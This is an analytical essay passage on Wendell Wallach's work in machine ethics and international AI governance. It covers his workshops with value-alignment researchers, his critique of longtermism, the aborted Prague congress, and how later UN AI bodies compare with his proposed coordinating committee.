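Vallor's essay in the report gives the ethicists' objections. A machine that learns from human behaviour needs good examples, and much of what people do is neither safe nor ethical. She also doubts that values such as justice and dignity can be turned into preferences for a machine to maximise. Society makes people wear seat belts, but it would be wrong to keep them in padded rooms for their own safety. No fixed rule separates the two cases, yet people can give reasons for treating them differently. A machine that had learned only the pattern of good behaviour would have no such reasons, so it could not explain itself, settle a conflict of values with someone else or learn properly from a moral mistake.

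Russell replied with a story about Alice and Bob, who each give a dollar to a homeless woman. Alice does it by reflex, while Bob is moved by the woman's situation and thinks about what would help. We may admire Bob more if they are people, but Russell could see no moral difference if they are machines with no inner experience, because we build machines for their consequences. Other defenders of value alignment added that a machine with its own ethical intelligence might revise its ethics and drift away from ours.

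The Alice and Bob story challenges Vallor's view that a machine's motives matter in themselves, but not Vallor's further claim that a machine without moral reasons would behave worse. Russell accepted that preferences were harder to handle than most AI researchers had assumed, because people's preferences conflict, some are malicious, and a machine can change them. He believed social media algorithms had done this by pushing users towards more extreme and predictable opinions. At the panel he said that most AI researchers, if they had thought about other people's preferences at all, would simply have added them up.

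Vallor was just as frank about the weaknesses of machine ethics, her own field. Most of its working projects still relied on rules, and a machine with a strict rule against lying would tell a murderer where the victim is hiding. She suggested that the two groups combine their methods. Learning from behaviour could make the rules less brittle, and ethicists could help improve the learning systems' goals. This is close to the hybrid approach that Wallach and Allen had recommended in *Moral Machines*, though the report describes no system that the two groups built together.

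### What came of the workshops

The workshops' clearest result is Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, gave it a large founding gift soon after the first workshop. Russell said this was partly because some participants had connections to foundations. One of them, Daniel Dewey, was an Open Philanthropy programme officer. But Russell's group already had the basic idea and some earlier funding, so the workshop helped a project that was under way. A discussion of children and AI at the third workshop also helped inspire a joint initiative by UNICEF and the World Economic Forum. Wallach and Anja Kaspersen founded the project that began planning an international congress. Kaspersen had attended all three workshops and was by then a UN disarmament official.

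The report's larger claims are much harder to accept. It credits the workshops with a "seminal role in catalyzing" a worldwide community of people working on AI safety and ethics. Its evidence is mostly a list of participants who became more prominent afterwards, such as Francesca Rossi of IBM, who helped start a conference on AI, ethics and society. But Rossi was already a leading AI researcher, and the organisers had invited people because they were leaders in their fields. Musk's donation also paid for 36 other projects, and six large technology companies were setting up the Partnership on AI in the same years. Selman called the workshops "a big factor" in his field's new interest in fairness and trustworthiness, but he was a co-chair. Even the report calls their influence on the wider debate "impossible to measure".

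Wallach himself made a more modest claim in 2019, telling the Future of Life Institute that the workshops had "sort of" broken open the door to conversation between the fields. He said he didn't care about machine ethics or value alignment as such. He wanted people to learn from each other and drop the arrogance he had seen on both sides.

### Too speculative for governments

Wallach also thought machine ethics and alignment research were converging, largely toward machine ethics. Once alignment researchers tried to build something, their experiments were so basic that he regarded them as machine ethics. He argued that a machine could not sort out a person's deepest preferences before it had gone through earlier stages, such as understanding what a preference or a norm is. He thought both fields had "got the cart in front of the horse", and he was still waiting for a breakthrough.

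Wallach did not think governments needed to deal with AGI yet, beyond perhaps funding some of the research and watching for signs that it was getting close. He was inclined to leave even the watching to the researchers already doing it. He preferred to build international oversight for existing AI, which could then be ready if something more dangerous emerged, though he admitted that this was "wishful thinking at this point". His interviewer, Lucas Perry, objected that governments would surely take an interest in machines more powerful than the human species. Wallach answered that messages to governments were complicated. He said that governments were developing autonomous weapons even though most of the world had come to see them as a bad idea.

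Wallach was also concerned about the long-term danger. He often showed audiences a slide of two robots kneeling over a human corpse, and told them that people might be inventing their own species out of existence. But he was "highly skeptical" that machines would come close to embodied understanding in the next hundred years. He meant the knowledge people get from their feelings and bodily states, such as the quiet of mind that can follow a right decision.

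### The quarrel with longtermism

By 2022 Wallach was more worried about who might profit from the idea of long-term risk than about the idea itself. Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority, because far more people may live then than are alive now. The philosopher William MacAskill had just made the case for it in *What We Owe the Future*. Kaspersen and Wallach called longtermism "an ethical Trojan horse" in *Long-termism* (2022), published by Carnegie Council.

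They started with trade-offs. An asteroid could destroy humanity, so some spending on asteroid defence is sensible, but spending a quarter of the world's resources on it would be absurd. Similarly, money spent on preventing a future pandemic cannot also be spent on treating people who are ill now. They argued that longtermism is a call to care about the future, without guidance on how much to give up for it or who should decide.

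Kaspersen and Wallach used the Trojan horse metaphor to question the motives of people who fund long-term research. They asked readers to imagine a billionaire whose technology does harm today and might wipe out humanity later. Regulating today's harms would cut into profits, so the billionaire funds research on the distant danger. The public then believes someone is dealing with the big problem and puts up with the smaller ones, as the billionaire intended. Kaspersen and Wallach said that institutes studying the risks of AGI got much of their money from the same billionaires who were racing to build advanced AI. They did not accuse MacAskill of bad faith, and they agreed that preventing human extinction might need more money.

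Effective altruists, whose movement gave rise to longtermism, replied that hardly any of them wanted to ignore the present. MacAskill had called the long-term future a key priority, not the only one, and spending on preventing extinction was so small that it could grow a great deal before anyone had to neglect the poor. People can also care about future generations without being utilitarians, contrary to what Kaspersen and Wallach implied. But some people in the movement conceded the point about trade-offs. The United Nations can't spend the same money twice, and rich countries have often paid for climate projects out of their aid budgets.

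The two sides were not very far apart on trade-offs. Kaspersen and Wallach gave too little evidence for their charge about motives. They named no billionaire and no regulation that such funding had delayed. Musk's money also paid for Wallach's own workshops and brought in critics of the focus on AGI, which weakens their case. Later events also went against the simple version of their argument, in which a billionaire pays for attention to distant dangers in order to avoid regulation now. In 2024, fear of those dangers led the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm to back a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

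### The view from 2026

Wallach's more recent remarks keep the same order of priorities. Kirkegaard's *A Yale ethicist who has studied AI for 25 years* reports that he said in 2026 that the real danger was not superintelligence but the absence of moral intelligence. Kirkegaard takes this to mean that people must design and oversee AI responsibly, not that machines need an ethical compass of their own. That is an odd reading, given that Wallach co-wrote *Moral Machines*, and it comes from a business blog. The chapter list for another interview, Human Layer AI's *AI Has No Conscience. Here's Why That's Dangerous*, suggests that he still cares what goes on inside the machine. It includes the question of whether AI can be moral ("Probably Not") and the claim that emotions are essential to ethical decisions, although the wording is the host's.

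Only some of Wallach's 2019 expectations have held up. Working machine ethics is no longer scarce, at least in the sense that companies now sell systems with ethical training. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution (*Claude's new constitution*), which it uses to train its Claude models. The document mostly explains why the model should act in certain ways, but it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. This mix of stated principles, learning and some reliance on judgment resembles the hybrid that Wallach and Allen wanted. The constitution also reflects the fear that alignment researchers raised at the workshops. Anthropic generally puts not undermining human oversight ahead of the model's own ethics, because training may have given the model flawed values. This does not guarantee that a model will behave well, but it goes well beyond the "low level implementations" that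 Wallach saw researchers struggling with in 2019.

The stages did not come in the order Wallach expected. In 2018 the Hastings report described computers as very poor at common sense, reasoning and planning. Language models have since learned to discuss norms and preferences from enormous amounts of text, without engineers first building those abilities one at a time. The same kind of model now proves theorems and carries out long programming jobs. Wallach had allowed for this possibility, saying he had "no idea" how the tools of AI would change the path.

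He was more clearly wrong about governments, which have gone well beyond leaving researchers to monitor AI. Britain set up a state institute to test advanced models in 2023, and the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

Wallach's doubt about embodied understanding covers a century that is mostly still ahead, and it is hard to say what would refute it. A language model can give sensible moral advice without a body or, as far as anyone knows, feelings. Wallach could reply that giving advice is not the same as understanding. But in *Moral Machines* he and Allen judged machines by their behaviour, and a machine could meet that standard without the understanding he thinks it will lack.

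## What came of the International Congress for the Governance of AI?

Wallach began trying to set up a GCC for AI in spring 2016 with a project called Building Global Infrastructure to Ensure that AI and Robotics Are Beneficial. He explained it in an unpublished article that he circulated widely. The project was to be a pilot for the global and regional committees. In their 2018 paper, Wallach and Marchant proposed holding a Global Congress first. They expected North American and European companies and institutions to dominate the early guidelines on AI. A congress in a fairly neutral country would let everyone else endorse or change those guidelines, and could lay the foundations for a permanent committee.

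This became the International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI). Wallach led it with James Clark, whose World Technology Network convened it jointly with the Carnegie Council. They held their first planning meeting in New York in September 2018, during the UN General Assembly. The report that Wallach edited for the Hastings Center called for the congress to meet by November 2019. The Hague, Hong Kong and Singapore offered to host it, but the organisers chose Prague and set the dates for 16–18 April 2020, five months later than the report had proposed.

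### The plan for Prague

Wallach described the procedure to the Future of Life Institute in November 2019. Six workshops, each with a dozen or more specialists, would pick the most promising ways to govern AI internationally. The Congress would debate and improve their proposals, and the participants would then vote to see whether there was an "overwhelming consensus" for taking any of them further. A GCC might be one of the proposals, but Wallach said he did not care which mechanism came first as long as people could trust it.

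The congress's votes would not have been binding. Wallach also admitted in Carnegie Council's *Agile Global Governance* (2020), a webinar recorded after the pandemic had begun, that the organisers could not choose the delegates or keep their numbers in proportion. A large majority would therefore have shown only what the people who came to Prague thought. Wallach hoped it would still have some influence, because companies do not like to be seen ignoring the public.

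Wallach thought every existing forum left somebody out. China, for example, had no part in writing the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. He was travelling to China about every two months and obtained a promise that the Chinese would attend. He invited Fu Ying, a senior Chinese diplomat, to be a vice-chair under Michael Møller, the former head of the UN's Geneva office. The organisers also wanted small nations, poor communities and indigenous peoples to take part. They planned a training session for delegates who knew little about digital technology, and an anonymous foundation offered a matching grant for scholarships.

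The organisers held workshops in Delhi, in Britain and at Stanford University, and another in Brussels in February 2020. The Brussels participants were mostly European Commission officials and experts from EU member states and civil society. According to GoodAI's *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020), they expected the move from ethical principles to rules to be "a daunting task". They suggested experiments that combined the enforcement of hard law with the flexibility of soft law, and noted that soft law works better in some countries than in others. They also wanted AI's intended and unintended effects to be measured, so that governments could tell whether a regulation was working. Cities could test both new AI systems and new rules for them.

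The Brussels group thought industry self-regulation often failed, and preferred to rely on outside standards bodies such as the IEEE. This conclusion went against the GCC's order of remedies, in which companies govern themselves before anyone writes a standard.

### Two online sessions

Six weeks before the April meeting, the organisers called it off because of COVID-19. According to the World Technology Network's *International Congress for the Governance of Artifical Intelligence (ICGAI)*, they moved it to October 2020, then to May 2021, and then replaced it with two online sessions on 23 March and 13 April 2021.

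At the first, Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation*, officials and researchers described their own organisations' work on AI governance. The second, Carnegie Council's *Meaningful Inclusivity in Governing the AI Revolution* (2021), gave more time to people whom such meetings usually overlook. Patrick Lafayette explained that blind people rely on devices that many of them cannot afford and had no say in designing. Trisha Ray of the Observer Research Foundation in Delhi pointed out that international forums favour people who can afford to keep attending and who speak the right language. But no young people spoke for their generation, and of the AI researchers Wallach would have put on the opening panel in Prague, only Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences took part.

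The speakers disagreed about how to govern AI internationally. Zlatko Lagumdzija, a former prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina, wanted an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Amandeep Singh Gill, who had chaired UN talks on autonomous weapons, thought treaties would be hard to agree and preferred to build up flexible norms. In Prague they could have debated this and voted on it, but online they could only give presentations, which Wallach regretted.

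The pandemic is why nobody went to Prague, but governments already had less reason to send someone to a privately organised meeting. When Wallach began planning the Congress, hardly anyone was working on international AI governance. By 2020 the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the World Economic Forum all were. Wallach believed that many of the undecided would have come at the last minute. The Trump administration, for instance, had told him just before the postponement that it was considering attending. We can't know whether he was right. The pandemic might not have stopped a congress held by November 2019, but the main proposal came out of a workshop held after that date.

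### The Global Governance Network for AI

That proposal was the Global Governance Network for AI (GGN-AI), which 20 to 25 experts drew up at the Stanford workshop. They included people from several governments, Microsoft and Google. They assumed that many bodies would share in governing AI, and wanted a mechanism to help those bodies cooperate. The mechanism they proposed is very close to a GCC. According to ICGAI's account of the initiative, it should monitor developments, raise concerns, act as an honest broker and look for solutions in engineering, ethics or oversight. It would probably have no power to enforce anything, at least at first.

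The membership was more original, because besides governments and large technology companies, the network would include people whose lives AI affects but who have little influence over which systems are used. Wallach drew attention to proposals for such groups to elect their own representatives, to avoid what he called "patronizing inclusivity", in which the powerful choose who speaks for everyone else. Elections would give the representatives a better claim to speak for their groups, but somebody would still have to decide which groups got a seat and check that the elections were fair.

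Wallach left open whether the network should belong to the UN, to another organisation or to a new one. He named no funder when he presented the idea in March 2021. Funding would have been a serious difficulty, because ICGAI ran almost entirely on volunteers, and organising elections among poor communities around the world would cost far more than holding two webinars.

The network was apparently never created. ICGAI calls it the initiative's "primary proposal" but reports no launch, and its *Events* page lists no events after the two sessions. Wallach said in April 2021 that a congress might still happen after the pandemic, but the initiative ended that year.

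### The idea after Prague

Wallach kept proposing coordinating bodies. *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach, 2022), a policy brief prepared for Saudi Arabia's 2020 G20 presidency, proposed that the G20 host one. This permanent committee would consist of heads of government and important non-state representatives, with co-chairs who changed every year. It would do much the same jobs as a GCC and also deal with AI security, although the G20 normally leaves security to others. Because all the members would have to agree to create it, the brief suggested starting with a voluntary forum.

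The G20 had political weight that ICGAI lacked, but most countries do not belong to it. Jelinek and colleagues proposed a separate secretariat through which other countries and civil society could contribute to official discussions. They would be consulted without becoming members, which falls well short of what Wallach wanted for Prague. The G20 did not set up the proposed committee. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, discussed this weakness in coordinating institutions generally. A coordinator can provide useful neutral ground, but it tends to promote whatever its members have in common, which may harm everyone outside. Rich participants can dominate the common position or join several coordinators at once. Admitting everyone, however, makes agreement slower.

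The next version came after the release of ChatGPT. Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), written with the IEEE, drew on two workshops that June in which Wallach took part. It has five components:

- a neutral technical organisation to identify the most widely accepted laws, standards and practices
- a Global AI Observatory
- a body with limited powers to enforce global standards
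- independent testing and certification
- free technical tools for checking AI systems

The observatory would keep four registries, covering harmful incidents, new and expected applications, the testing history of AI systems, and the origins of their data, code and models. A country without its own testing laboratory could look up how a system had performed elsewhere before allowing it in.

The framework is stricter than the plans for Prague. It would have some enforcement powers, whereas ICGAI had expected any new mechanism to begin without them. Companies could advise on the norms but would have no final say over them. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023) set out the detailed proposal for the observatory in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*. The observatory was not Wallach's own idea, and he did not co-write the paper. According to The Geneva Observer's *AI’s Pugwash Moment*,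 the observatory was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

*A Practical Multilevel Governance Framework for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Pöhler, Diepold and Wallach, 2024) sorts everyone involved in AI into six levels: international, national, domain (such as an industry), organisation, team and individual. At each level, people have tools that guide their decisions, from international treaties to a programmer's personal code of ethics. Links between the levels run in both directions. For example, a standards body can certify a company's product, and the company's engineers can propose changes to the standard. One of the diagrams still has ICGAI in its title, so at least part of the framework probably dates from the Congress. The framework could help a coordinator see who should be talking to whom, but it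 does not create a new institution to do the coordinating.

### Wallach and the United Nations

ICGAI's strongest claim to influence concerns the UN. In 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, and Wallach was one of its advisers. He told the Future of Life Institute that the panel had drawn on his research, among other people's, when it recommended a "network of networks" very similar to a GCC. According to Pöhler and colleagues' summary, the panel's 2019 report described overlapping mechanisms, institutions that hardly communicated and too little data to judge whether policies worked. Marchant and Wallach had said much the same about nanotechnology in 2015.

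An adviser's published proposal plausibly had some effect, but the evidence is Wallach's own account. In March 2021 he went further and said that the ideas behind the GGN-AI had also contributed to the panel's work. Only the older ideas could have done so, because the panel had reported before the Stanford workshop took place. Wallach said that his project built on many other people's proposals, and that people forget this kind of borrowing when institutions compete for credit.

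The panel's work led to a plan for a UN advisory body on AI, and ICGAI contributed to the consultations on it. Guterres appointed the body in October 2023. Its 39 members included at least five people from ICGAI's published list of advisers: Gill (by then the UN's technology envoy), Yi Zeng, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, the technology policy researcher Arisa Ema and the investor Jaan Tallinn. A month earlier, Wallach and Anja Kaspersen had sent Gill's office the 2023 framework, in Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023). Wallach's ideas could have reached the body through these five members or through the submission. But all five were prominent in the field and had plenty of other sources, and the submission does not prove that anyone adopted the framework.

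In 2024 the advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who write an annual report summarising research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties, with the first planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The table compares their mandates with the jobs that Wallach and Marchant proposed for a GCC in 2018.

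| Job of a GCC | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Collect all governance programmes in one place | No; it collects research on AI | Partly; countries share their practices, but nobody has to keep a full list |
| Find gaps, overlaps and contradictions in the rules | Only where researchers have studied them | Partly; it can discuss whether different countries' rules are compatible |
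| Warn of new problems | Yes, in its reports | Only by discussing the panel's findings |
| Score programmes against their own goals | No | No |
| Give interested parties a place to meet | No | Yes |
| Be a trusted source for the press and public | Yes, if its reports earn that trust | No |
| Negotiate a solution to a particular problem | No | It could start such talks, but has no duty to finish them |

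Together, the two bodies provide the warnings, the public information and the forum fairly well, but neither has the job of following every programme throughout the year, telling an organisation that its code is not working, or bringing the right people together until they agree on a remedy. The panel's reports must not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI, although autonomous weapons were one of Wallach and Marchant's main reasons for wanting a global committee.

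The UN has been more inclusive than ICGAI could have been, since every member state can join the Dialogue. Civil society groups have also contributed. For example, MAP-AI, an initiative that promotes underrepresented voices, gave its *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue* (2026). But these groups do not elect representatives with their own seats, as Wallach had hoped they would. Universal membership has not brought agreement either. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

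In the table, the UN bodies most resemble a GCC in features that many other people had also proposed. In 2018, for instance, France and Canada had called for an international panel on AI inspired by the IPCC, and international forums are commonplace. The bodies least resemble a GCC in the jobs that were most distinctively Marchant and Wallach's, such as scoring other organisations' programmes and negotiating who should fill each gap. One would expect to find those jobs if the UN had worked from their design. Wallach more likely helped to spread a general case for coordination, through the panel he advised and the people he brought together, than supplied the plan for either body.
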